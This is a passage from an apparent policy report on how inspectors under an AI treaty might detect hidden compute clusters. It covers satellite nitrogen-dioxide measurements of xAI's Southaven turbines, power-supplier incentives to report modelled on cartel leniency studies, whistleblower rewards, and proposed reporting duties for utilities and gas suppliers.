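NASA's TEMPO instrument makes this measurement over North America every hour of daylight, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres. The European TROPOMI instrument covers the whole world about once a day, with slightly larger pixels. These images are too coarse to show a single turbine, but they can show a persistent patch of pollution around a group of turbines.

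Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO to look for NOx from xAI's turbines at Southaven. A single image is too noisy, so they rotated the hourly images to align the wind direction and combined those from each two-week period. This lined up any plume from the turbines and averaged out much of the random noise. They subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived and used the wind speed to convert the remaining plume into an emission rate.

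A plume was first detected in December 2025, about four months after the first turbines arrived. By then the site had roughly 500 megawatts of turbines, few of which would have had strong emission controls. The plume implied emissions of 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. From March to mid-August 2026, estimated emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, tested whether the change would stand out in a national search. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half compared with the two previous years, the most anomalous increase among the 656 urban locations they compared using TROPOMI. They also searched TEMPO data for persistent increases across the contiguous United States, without specifying a location in advance. Southaven came first or second in every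 version of the search that could be ranked, and whenever it came second, the site of a wildfire in Colorado came first.

That search comes closer than anything else here to finding an unknown power plant from space. But the plant was very large, with 1.0 to 1.8 gigawatts of turbines in those months, and the increase stayed small while the fleet was below 0.7 gigawatts. Qiang and colleagues estimate that each extra 100 megawatts of turbines without strong controls raised the local measurement by 0.16 × 10^15 molecules per square centimetre, while their four-month comparison had a margin of error of about 0.5 × 10^15. By this rough estimate, a plant would need at least 300 megawatts of such turbines to be detected, enough to power about 190,000 H100s and their cooling.

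Much larger plants can go undetected if they have good emission controls. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. xAI's permit for 41 permanent turbines, totaling 1,200 megawatts, requires SCR and limits nitrogen oxide emissions to about 47 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues say their method would not detect that amount. Detectable nitrogen dioxide is therefore a sign of a large, dirty power plant, but failing to detect it would not be enough for an inspector to clear a suspected site.

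The measurements are also a poor guide to how much electricity a plant generates. Qiang and colleagues built an emissions inventory from the turbines' models, their emission rates and how much they ran. It averaged 216 kilograms an hour from April to July, only a quarter of Gauld and colleagues' satellite figure of 870. At the inventory's average of about 0.37 kilograms per megawatt-hour, 216 kilograms an hour corresponds to about 590 megawatts of generation. The satellite figure would correspond to about 2,400 megawatts, more than all the turbines on site could produce.

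Gauld and colleagues multiplied their result for Southaven by 1.78 because TEMPO underestimated the emissions of seven power plants with known outputs. This correction explains some of the gap, but their uncorrected figure would still be more than twice the inventory's. Qiang and colleagues checked their own figure against gas deliveries from mid-July to September, which implied 181 to 309 kilograms an hour. The lower figure looks better supported, but both the inventory and the gas check rely on emission rates that engineers measured in tests. If xAI's turbines ran at low power, where emission controls work less well, the true figure could be higher.

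### Neighbouring power plants and heavy industry

At a data centre powered by the grid, outside observers may see only a large building, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. On-site generation adds exhaust stacks, extra heat, a fuel supply and sometimes a plume. The combination is better evidence of a data centre than any single feature, since a warehouse can have a large pale roof and a factory can have a gas turbine, but few places have rows of turbines next to a building covered in cooling fans.

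The same equipment is weaker evidence in an industrial district, where a steelworks or refinery may have its own power plant, hot stacks, gas pipeline and substation. An analyst who saw another row of turbines there could reasonably assume that they served the works. At Ajman, a water and electricity company's power station stands close to the data centre, and an image alone does not show whether it supplies the data centre. Analysts can also overlook off-site plants. An analyst who studied only the Colossus 2 building would have missed its power plant in Southaven.

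Nearby sources of pollution are particularly hard to tell apart by satellite. A TVA gas power station stands about 1.5 kilometres from xAI's turbines at Southaven, close enough to fall in the same TEMPO pixel. Qiang and colleagues could rule it out as the cause of the increase they observed because it reports its emissions to the federal government every hour. It emitted only about 20 kilograms an hour, and they calculate that the increase would have required about 75 times the combined emissions of that station and another one nearby. A country hiding a cluster might withhold or falsify such figures.

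Wind and timing can help locate a pollution source where reports are missing. At Southaven the increase extended downwind, was strongest in weak winds and grew as more turbines arrived. This is good evidence of a new near-ground source at the turbine site. In a steel town, the same evidence would not show whether the source was a furnace or a power plant for computers. South Korea's GEMS instrument takes similar hourly measurements over much of East Asia, but many of China's industrial regions have far more background pollution than Memphis.

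| Method | Detail | How often | Smallest site detected in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial visible images | 30 to 50 cm | On order, if the sky is clear | All of Clymer's sampled data centres above 10 MW; individual turbines at a known address |
| Sentinel-2 visible images | 10 m | About every 5 days | The 100 MW Ajman site, during construction |
| Infrared from orbit | 3.5 m (HotSat-2) or 100 m (Landsat) | On order for HotSat-2; every 8 days for Landsat | None |
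| Infrared from aircraft | Individual exhaust stacks | Whenever someone can fly | At least nine running turbines at Southaven |
| Nitrogen dioxide from TEMPO | 2 by 4.5 km | Hourly in daylight, but averaged over weeks | About 500 MW of turbines, few with strong emission controls |

A cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s needs 16 to 156 megawatts, including cooling, so visible images are the only satellite method in the table with any record of detecting sites of that size.

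### Combining images with records and witnesses

Foreign inspectors can buy images without asking the host government, and these can reveal buildings that the owner never declared, including those with no electricity account. Once inspectors have found a site, a meter reading is much better for measuring its load. Epoch's cooling model could put a site that draws 100 megawatts anywhere from 50 to 200, while a utility that bills the customer every month knows the figure to within a percent or so. If the site is off the grid, gas contracts can provide some of the same information. Qiang and colleagues found in federal filings that the pipeline capacity contracted for the Southaven site rose on 7 May 2026, the same month the turbines reached 1.5 gigawatts.

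Neither source shows what the chips are doing. Because the contracts are secret, Epoch's researchers often cannot tell who uses a data centre even after identifying its owner, counting its fans and estimating its power. An employee or contractor who had worked inside the data centre could say which chips it held and who was using them.

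## Whether a power supplier would report a hidden cluster

A supplier that knowingly powers a hidden cluster makes money from it for as long as the cluster stays secret. Leniency can spare the supplier punishment if it reports the cluster, but does not replace the lost income.

### When reporting pays

A knowing supplier has a financial reason to report when the reward and the penalty it avoids are together worth more than the business it loses and the retaliation it expects. As a formula, it reports if

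R + (pF − f) > B + qD

R is the reward. F is the penalty the supplier would face if somebody else exposed the cluster, and p is the probability of that exposure. If the supplier reports, the penalty falls to f, which is zero under full immunity. B is the profit the supplier would give up, q is the probability of retaliation, and D is the damage retaliation would do.

Suppose a utility sells a hidden cluster 100 megawatts at $60 per megawatt-hour and keeps a tenth of the revenue as profit. It earns about $5.3 million a year, or $26 million over the five years left on the contract. Assume it would get full immunity but no reward for reporting, and expects no retaliation. If the fine is $100 million, reporting is worthwhile only if the utility thinks there is more than a 26% chance that somebody else will expose the cluster in those five years. If the fine is $500 million, a chance of about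 5% is enough. A reward of $30 million would make reporting worthwhile even if the utility saw no chance of exposure.

These prices and fines are invented, and the formula leaves out conscience, which might matter a lot to someone who thinks the cluster is dangerous. But the formula does show which terms differ between suppliers.

### Four suppliers and their incentives

An investor-owned utility is probably the supplier most likely to report a hidden cluster. It has many other customers, so $5 million a year matters less to it than a prosecution that could frighten its lenders or lead to the loss of its licence. Its main worry about reporting might be losing other data-centre business. Data centres account for nearly all the growth in demand that PJM expects, and a developer who values secrecy might avoid a utility known for informing on customers.

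A municipal utility belongs to a city, which would lose jobs and property taxes as well as profit on electricity if the site closed. A fine is also a weaker deterrent, because residents end up paying it, while the mayor who attracted the site may pay nothing. In Fuzhou, the city's most powerful official promoted the cryptocurrency mine himself. The manager of a municipal utility who reported a site like that would be exposing a project that the city's own leadership supported.

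A turbine lessor may depend on one customer, as Solaris did when xAI made up two thirds of its order book. Losing that customer could ruin the lessor in a normal market, but turbines are so scarce in 2026 that it could probably rent them to somebody else fairly soon, losing only a few months' rent and the cost of moving them. It would have more reason to worry about recovering the turbines, which are on the customer's site. If the shortage ends, lessors will have a stronger reason not to report a hidden cluster.

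A state-owned grid company's incentives depend on who is hiding the cluster. If a private firm is hiding it from the government, the grid company would probably report it, because the government owns the company and wants to know. If the government is hiding it from other countries, the grid company would face no penalty at home for staying silent and could hardly accept a foreign reward for reporting. Its managers could also go to prison for talking. No realistic payment to the company would change this, but an engineer who could leave the country might still report the cluster.

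### Evidence from price-fixing cartels

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested leniency in a laboratory by pairing anonymous subjects as rival firms in a repeated pricing game. Each round, a pair could discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. Each subject then chose a price between 0 and 12. Under the antitrust rules, a subject could report the cartel either before or after seeing the other's price.

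If both subjects competed, the expected price was 3 and each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. A subject who agreed on 9 but secretly charged 7 earned 296, while the partner earned 20. Subjects therefore had a strong short-run incentive to cheat, even without a competition authority.

The experiment compared four sets of rules:

1. Cartels were legal.
2. Cartel members risked a fine.
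3. Members risked a fine, but the first to report got leniency.
4. The first to report also got a reward, paid out of the other member's fine.

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised average prices, because the threat of being reported kept members of the remaining cartels from cheating each other. Leniency reduced the number of cartels further, and when a member cheated and reported, the pair almost never formed a cartel again. But the cartels that did form were more stable than legal cartels, and average prices were no lower than where cartels were legal.

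Rewards worked much better. Average prices fell to the competitive level, a third of the price that would have maximized a pair's combined profit. Some subjects still formed cartels, but mainly to report their partner and collect the reward. A reward for exposing hidden clusters might have a similar effect, since an owner looking for a discreet supplier could not be sure that the supplier wasn't after the reward.

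Bigoni and colleagues also tried denying leniency to the ringleader, as American policy does. Leniency deterred cartels as well as before, although prices rose. They call this result very preliminary, though it is mildly encouraging for a treaty, which would presumably offer immunity to suppliers but not the cluster's owner.

The subjects risked only a few points in a game, far less than a real supplier, which risks its business. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009), another account of the same experiment, reports differences between the sessions in Stockholm and Rome and suggests that culture may affect which policy works best. A reward that tempts an engineer to report a cluster in one country may therefore be less effective in another.

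Field studies look at real firms but cannot count undiscovered cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore modelled how cartels form and end, then tested the model's predictions on every American cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years. If leniency works, discoveries should rise at first as existing cartels confess, then fall because fewer firms start new ones. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. A study of the European Union's 1996 leniency programme found no significant increase in deterrence. The real-world evidence is favourable but mixed, and neither study tested what happens when a supplier holds the incriminating information.

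### Why a utility differs from a cartel member

Cartel members know what the offence is because they agreed to commit it, and they usually have to talk about it. *The Leniency Rule Revisited* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2021) describes robust experimental evidence that communication is important in cartels. A utility and its customer, by contrast, never need to discuss what the customer's chips compute.

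A utility that believes it is supplying an ordinary data centre has committed no offence, so F is zero and immunity is worth nothing to it. A reward might still interest a utility that suspects its customer, but only if there is a fair chance that the suspicion is right. If the utility thinks there is a 10% chance that the customer is breaking the agreement, a $20 million reward is worth $2 million to it on average, which is less than half of one year's profit from the customer in the earlier example.

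Leniency could even make ignorance more attractive. A manager who asks a customer an awkward question might get an honest answer, and the utility would then have to report the customer or become an accomplice. If the manager doesn't ask, the utility can keep the customer without becoming an accomplice. A treaty that punished only knowing suppliers would reward not asking, unless it also required suppliers to ask.

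### How many parties have to keep quiet

Suppose five outside parties know about a hidden cluster, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in any given year. The chance that all five stay silent for a year is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the chance of at least one report is 22.6%. If the owner generates power on site and no longer needs the utility, four parties remain and the chance of a report falls to 18.5%. But if the owner then has to bring in three new suppliers who also know about the cluster, there are seven parties and the chance rises to 30.2%.

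| Situation | Chance of a report in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five knowing parties, including the utility | 22.6% | 72% |
| Four, without the utility | 18.5% | 64% |
| Seven, with three informed suppliers in place of the utility | 30.2% | 83% |
| Seven, with an even chance that all are loyal | 26.1% | 49% |
| Seven, each with a 0.5% yearly chance because they fear the state | 3.4% | 16% |

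The third row, which favors inspectors, assumes that the turbine lessor, the gas supplier and the maintenance company all know about the breach, but they can do their work without knowing. If none of them knows, only four parties could knowingly report it, and on-site power slightly lowers the chance that one does. If the utility didn't know either, the number was already four, and leaving the grid doesn't change that chance.

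Loyalty makes the parties' choices depend on one another. In the fourth row, there is a 50% chance that the owner has chosen only people who will never talk, such as relatives or officers from one military unit. Otherwise, each party has a 10% chance of reporting each year. Each party's average annual chance of reporting is still 5%, and the figure for the first year hardly changes. But the chance of a report cannot exceed 50%, however many suppliers the owner adds or however long the inspectors wait.

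State control has a larger effect. A government that can threaten every supplier may cut each one's chance of reporting to a tenth of its original level, as in the last row. Seven threatened suppliers are then less likely to produce a report than a single supplier at the original 5%. An inspector should therefore care more about how freely suppliers can speak than about how many there are.

The 5% is only an assumption, and the Fuzhou mine suggests that it is far too high for ordinary employees. More than 1,000 people worked there over about three years. If each had a 5% yearly chance of successfully exposing the mine, it would almost certainly have been exposed. For the mine to have an even chance of lasting that long, each person's yearly chance would have to be about 0.02%. Some employees may not have known that anything was wrong, and others may have complained to officials who were protecting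 the company.

Suppliers who distrust each other may report sooner than the table suggests. Suppose each of the five parties has the same stakes as the utility in the earlier example, with a $100 million fine. If each party believes that the other four each have a 5% chance of reporting in any year, it will put the chance of exposure over five years at 64%. Reporting is the better choice above 26%, so all five have a reason to report immediately. If each believes that the others' yearly chance is only 1%, the estimated risk over five years falls to 18%, and all five do better by staying silent.

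With a $500 million fine, reporting would pay even at 1%. Another laboratory study, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014), supports this part of the reasoning. It found that when the first to report got immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of finding them without a report. The subjects mainly feared that their partners would report them. Inspectors can add to that fear by visibly investigating a site, and most firms that apply for leniency in the United States do so only after an investigation has begun.

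### Rewards and protection for employees

Published treaty proposals focus on individuals, who are often easier to persuade to report than companies are. An employee who reports a customer may lose their job, but the employer loses the customer's business, so the employee might gain from reporting even when the company would not.

Baker and colleagues list energy suppliers' staff among the people who might know about undeclared AI computing. They suggest offering rewards, asylum and anonymous reporting, with payments limited to cases that inspectors can confirm independently. Wasil and colleagues also recommend financial incentives, and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case against the bank Merrill Lynch, three whistleblowers shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement.

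A treaty might have no comparable fine to share, especially if a government owned the cluster. It could instead pay whoever reported the cluster a percentage of the value of any chips that inspectors seized. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, so 10% would be $31 million, or about 300 years' pay for an engineer who earns $100,000 a year. This funding method is an inference, and it would work only if somebody could seize the chips.

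Scher and colleagues are more cautious about payments, which they mention only as a possible addition to their draft's protections, because other countries might see them as "paying citizens to defect". The draft forbids using the courts to retaliate against whistleblowers, which might protect an employee who had knowingly helped to supply the cluster. But it describes whistleblowers as individuals, so a utility company would probably need a separate promise of immunity.

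The proposals also disagree about how well such programmes would work. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of any size down to 16 H100s. They argue that countries would sign the agreement only if concern about AI were widespread, so some insiders would share that concern. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the programmes would be, since a government could divide the work so that few people understand it and then choose those few for their loyalty. The second view seems more accurate for power suppliers. A turbine mechanic may know only that the site uses a lot of gas, and so may have less reason to report it than an AI researcher who knows what the secret project is for and may fear the result.

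Still, mechanics and electricians may become more important as witnesses. Google's paper on its first Gemini models credits 1,254 contributors, but AI may take over much of the work of developing models. Baker and colleagues expect the people who build and maintain data centres to be among the workers who remain.

A frightened employee also needs a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, and that everyone stay for the same length of time so that nobody can tell who talked. Large firms could not send their whole staff, but a utility could send the few dozen people who handle its biggest connections. The visits require the government's cooperation, though inspectors would learn something from a refusal.

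### Duties for power suppliers

Companies themselves could also be required to check their customers, register off-grid generators and, if they supply gas or turbines, file reports. These measures are inferred from banking, nuclear safeguards and existing power rules, not taken from a draft treaty.

Customer checks would deal with deliberate ignorance. Before connecting a load above, say, 5 megawatts, a utility would have to find out who ultimately owns the site, who will use the computers and whether the treaty's register lists them. It would repeat the check whenever the tenant changed. Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. They propose that financial institutions also flag large purchases of AI hardware. Requiring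 utilities to flag large users of electricity is a natural extension of that proposal.

An ownership check costing a few thousand dollars would add little to the largest customers' expenses, since Texas already charges at least $100,000 for a first load study. The cost would matter more if the threshold were low enough to include every supermarket and hospital.

A register of off-grid generators would cover sites that no utility serves. The owner of any plant above the threshold would have to declare its location and what it powers. Failing to register would be an offence that a mechanic or gas driver could recognise without knowing anything about AI, whereas now they see only a large load. Factories and hospitals would resent the paperwork, and governments would probably exempt military bases, which are among the more likely places for a state to hide a cluster.

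Turbine makers, lessors and gas companies could provide a check on that register by reporting large deliveries. Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that data-centre suppliers' private documents could help to reveal hidden sites, although they treat it as a supplement to stronger methods. In nuclear safeguards, many governments already report exports of specialised equipment to international inspectors. A gas company could report new customers who take more than about 3 million cubic feet a day, slightly less than the amount needed to power and cool 10,000 H100s. The reports would miss machines from countries outside the agreement, and resold machines could be hard to trace unless the new owner also had to report.

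Confidentiality is a serious objection to all three duties. Competitors would like to know who is building what, and an enemy could use a complete list of data centres and their power plants to choose targets. Giving inspectors only the entries that don't match the treaty's register would reduce the risk, but somebody would still have to hold the full list. Many power companies would also be reluctant to give a foreign government details of their customers, even through an international body.

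False alarms could be just as troublesome. Suppose a country has 2,000 large electricity customers, ten of which are hiding clusters. If the customer checks flag nine of the ten but also 5% of the honest customers, inspectors will have about 109 sites to investigate, and only one in twelve will contain a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so visiting all the sites would take more than five years. National officials could clear most of them sooner if other countries trusted those officials.

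Suppliers might report too much. A utility that faces a fine for missing a hidden cluster, but none for accusing an honest customer, will tend to report anything unusual. American banks file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, partly for this reason. Paying only for confirmed tips discourages careless accusations by individuals, but it doesn't deter companies that report to avoid fines.

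A wrong accusation could waste an inspector's time, and it could also lead to sabotage or an attack. Scher and colleagues' draft allows a country to take either step against a site as a last resort, if the country has credible evidence that somebody there is trying to build superintelligence. A power record alone should never count as such evidence.
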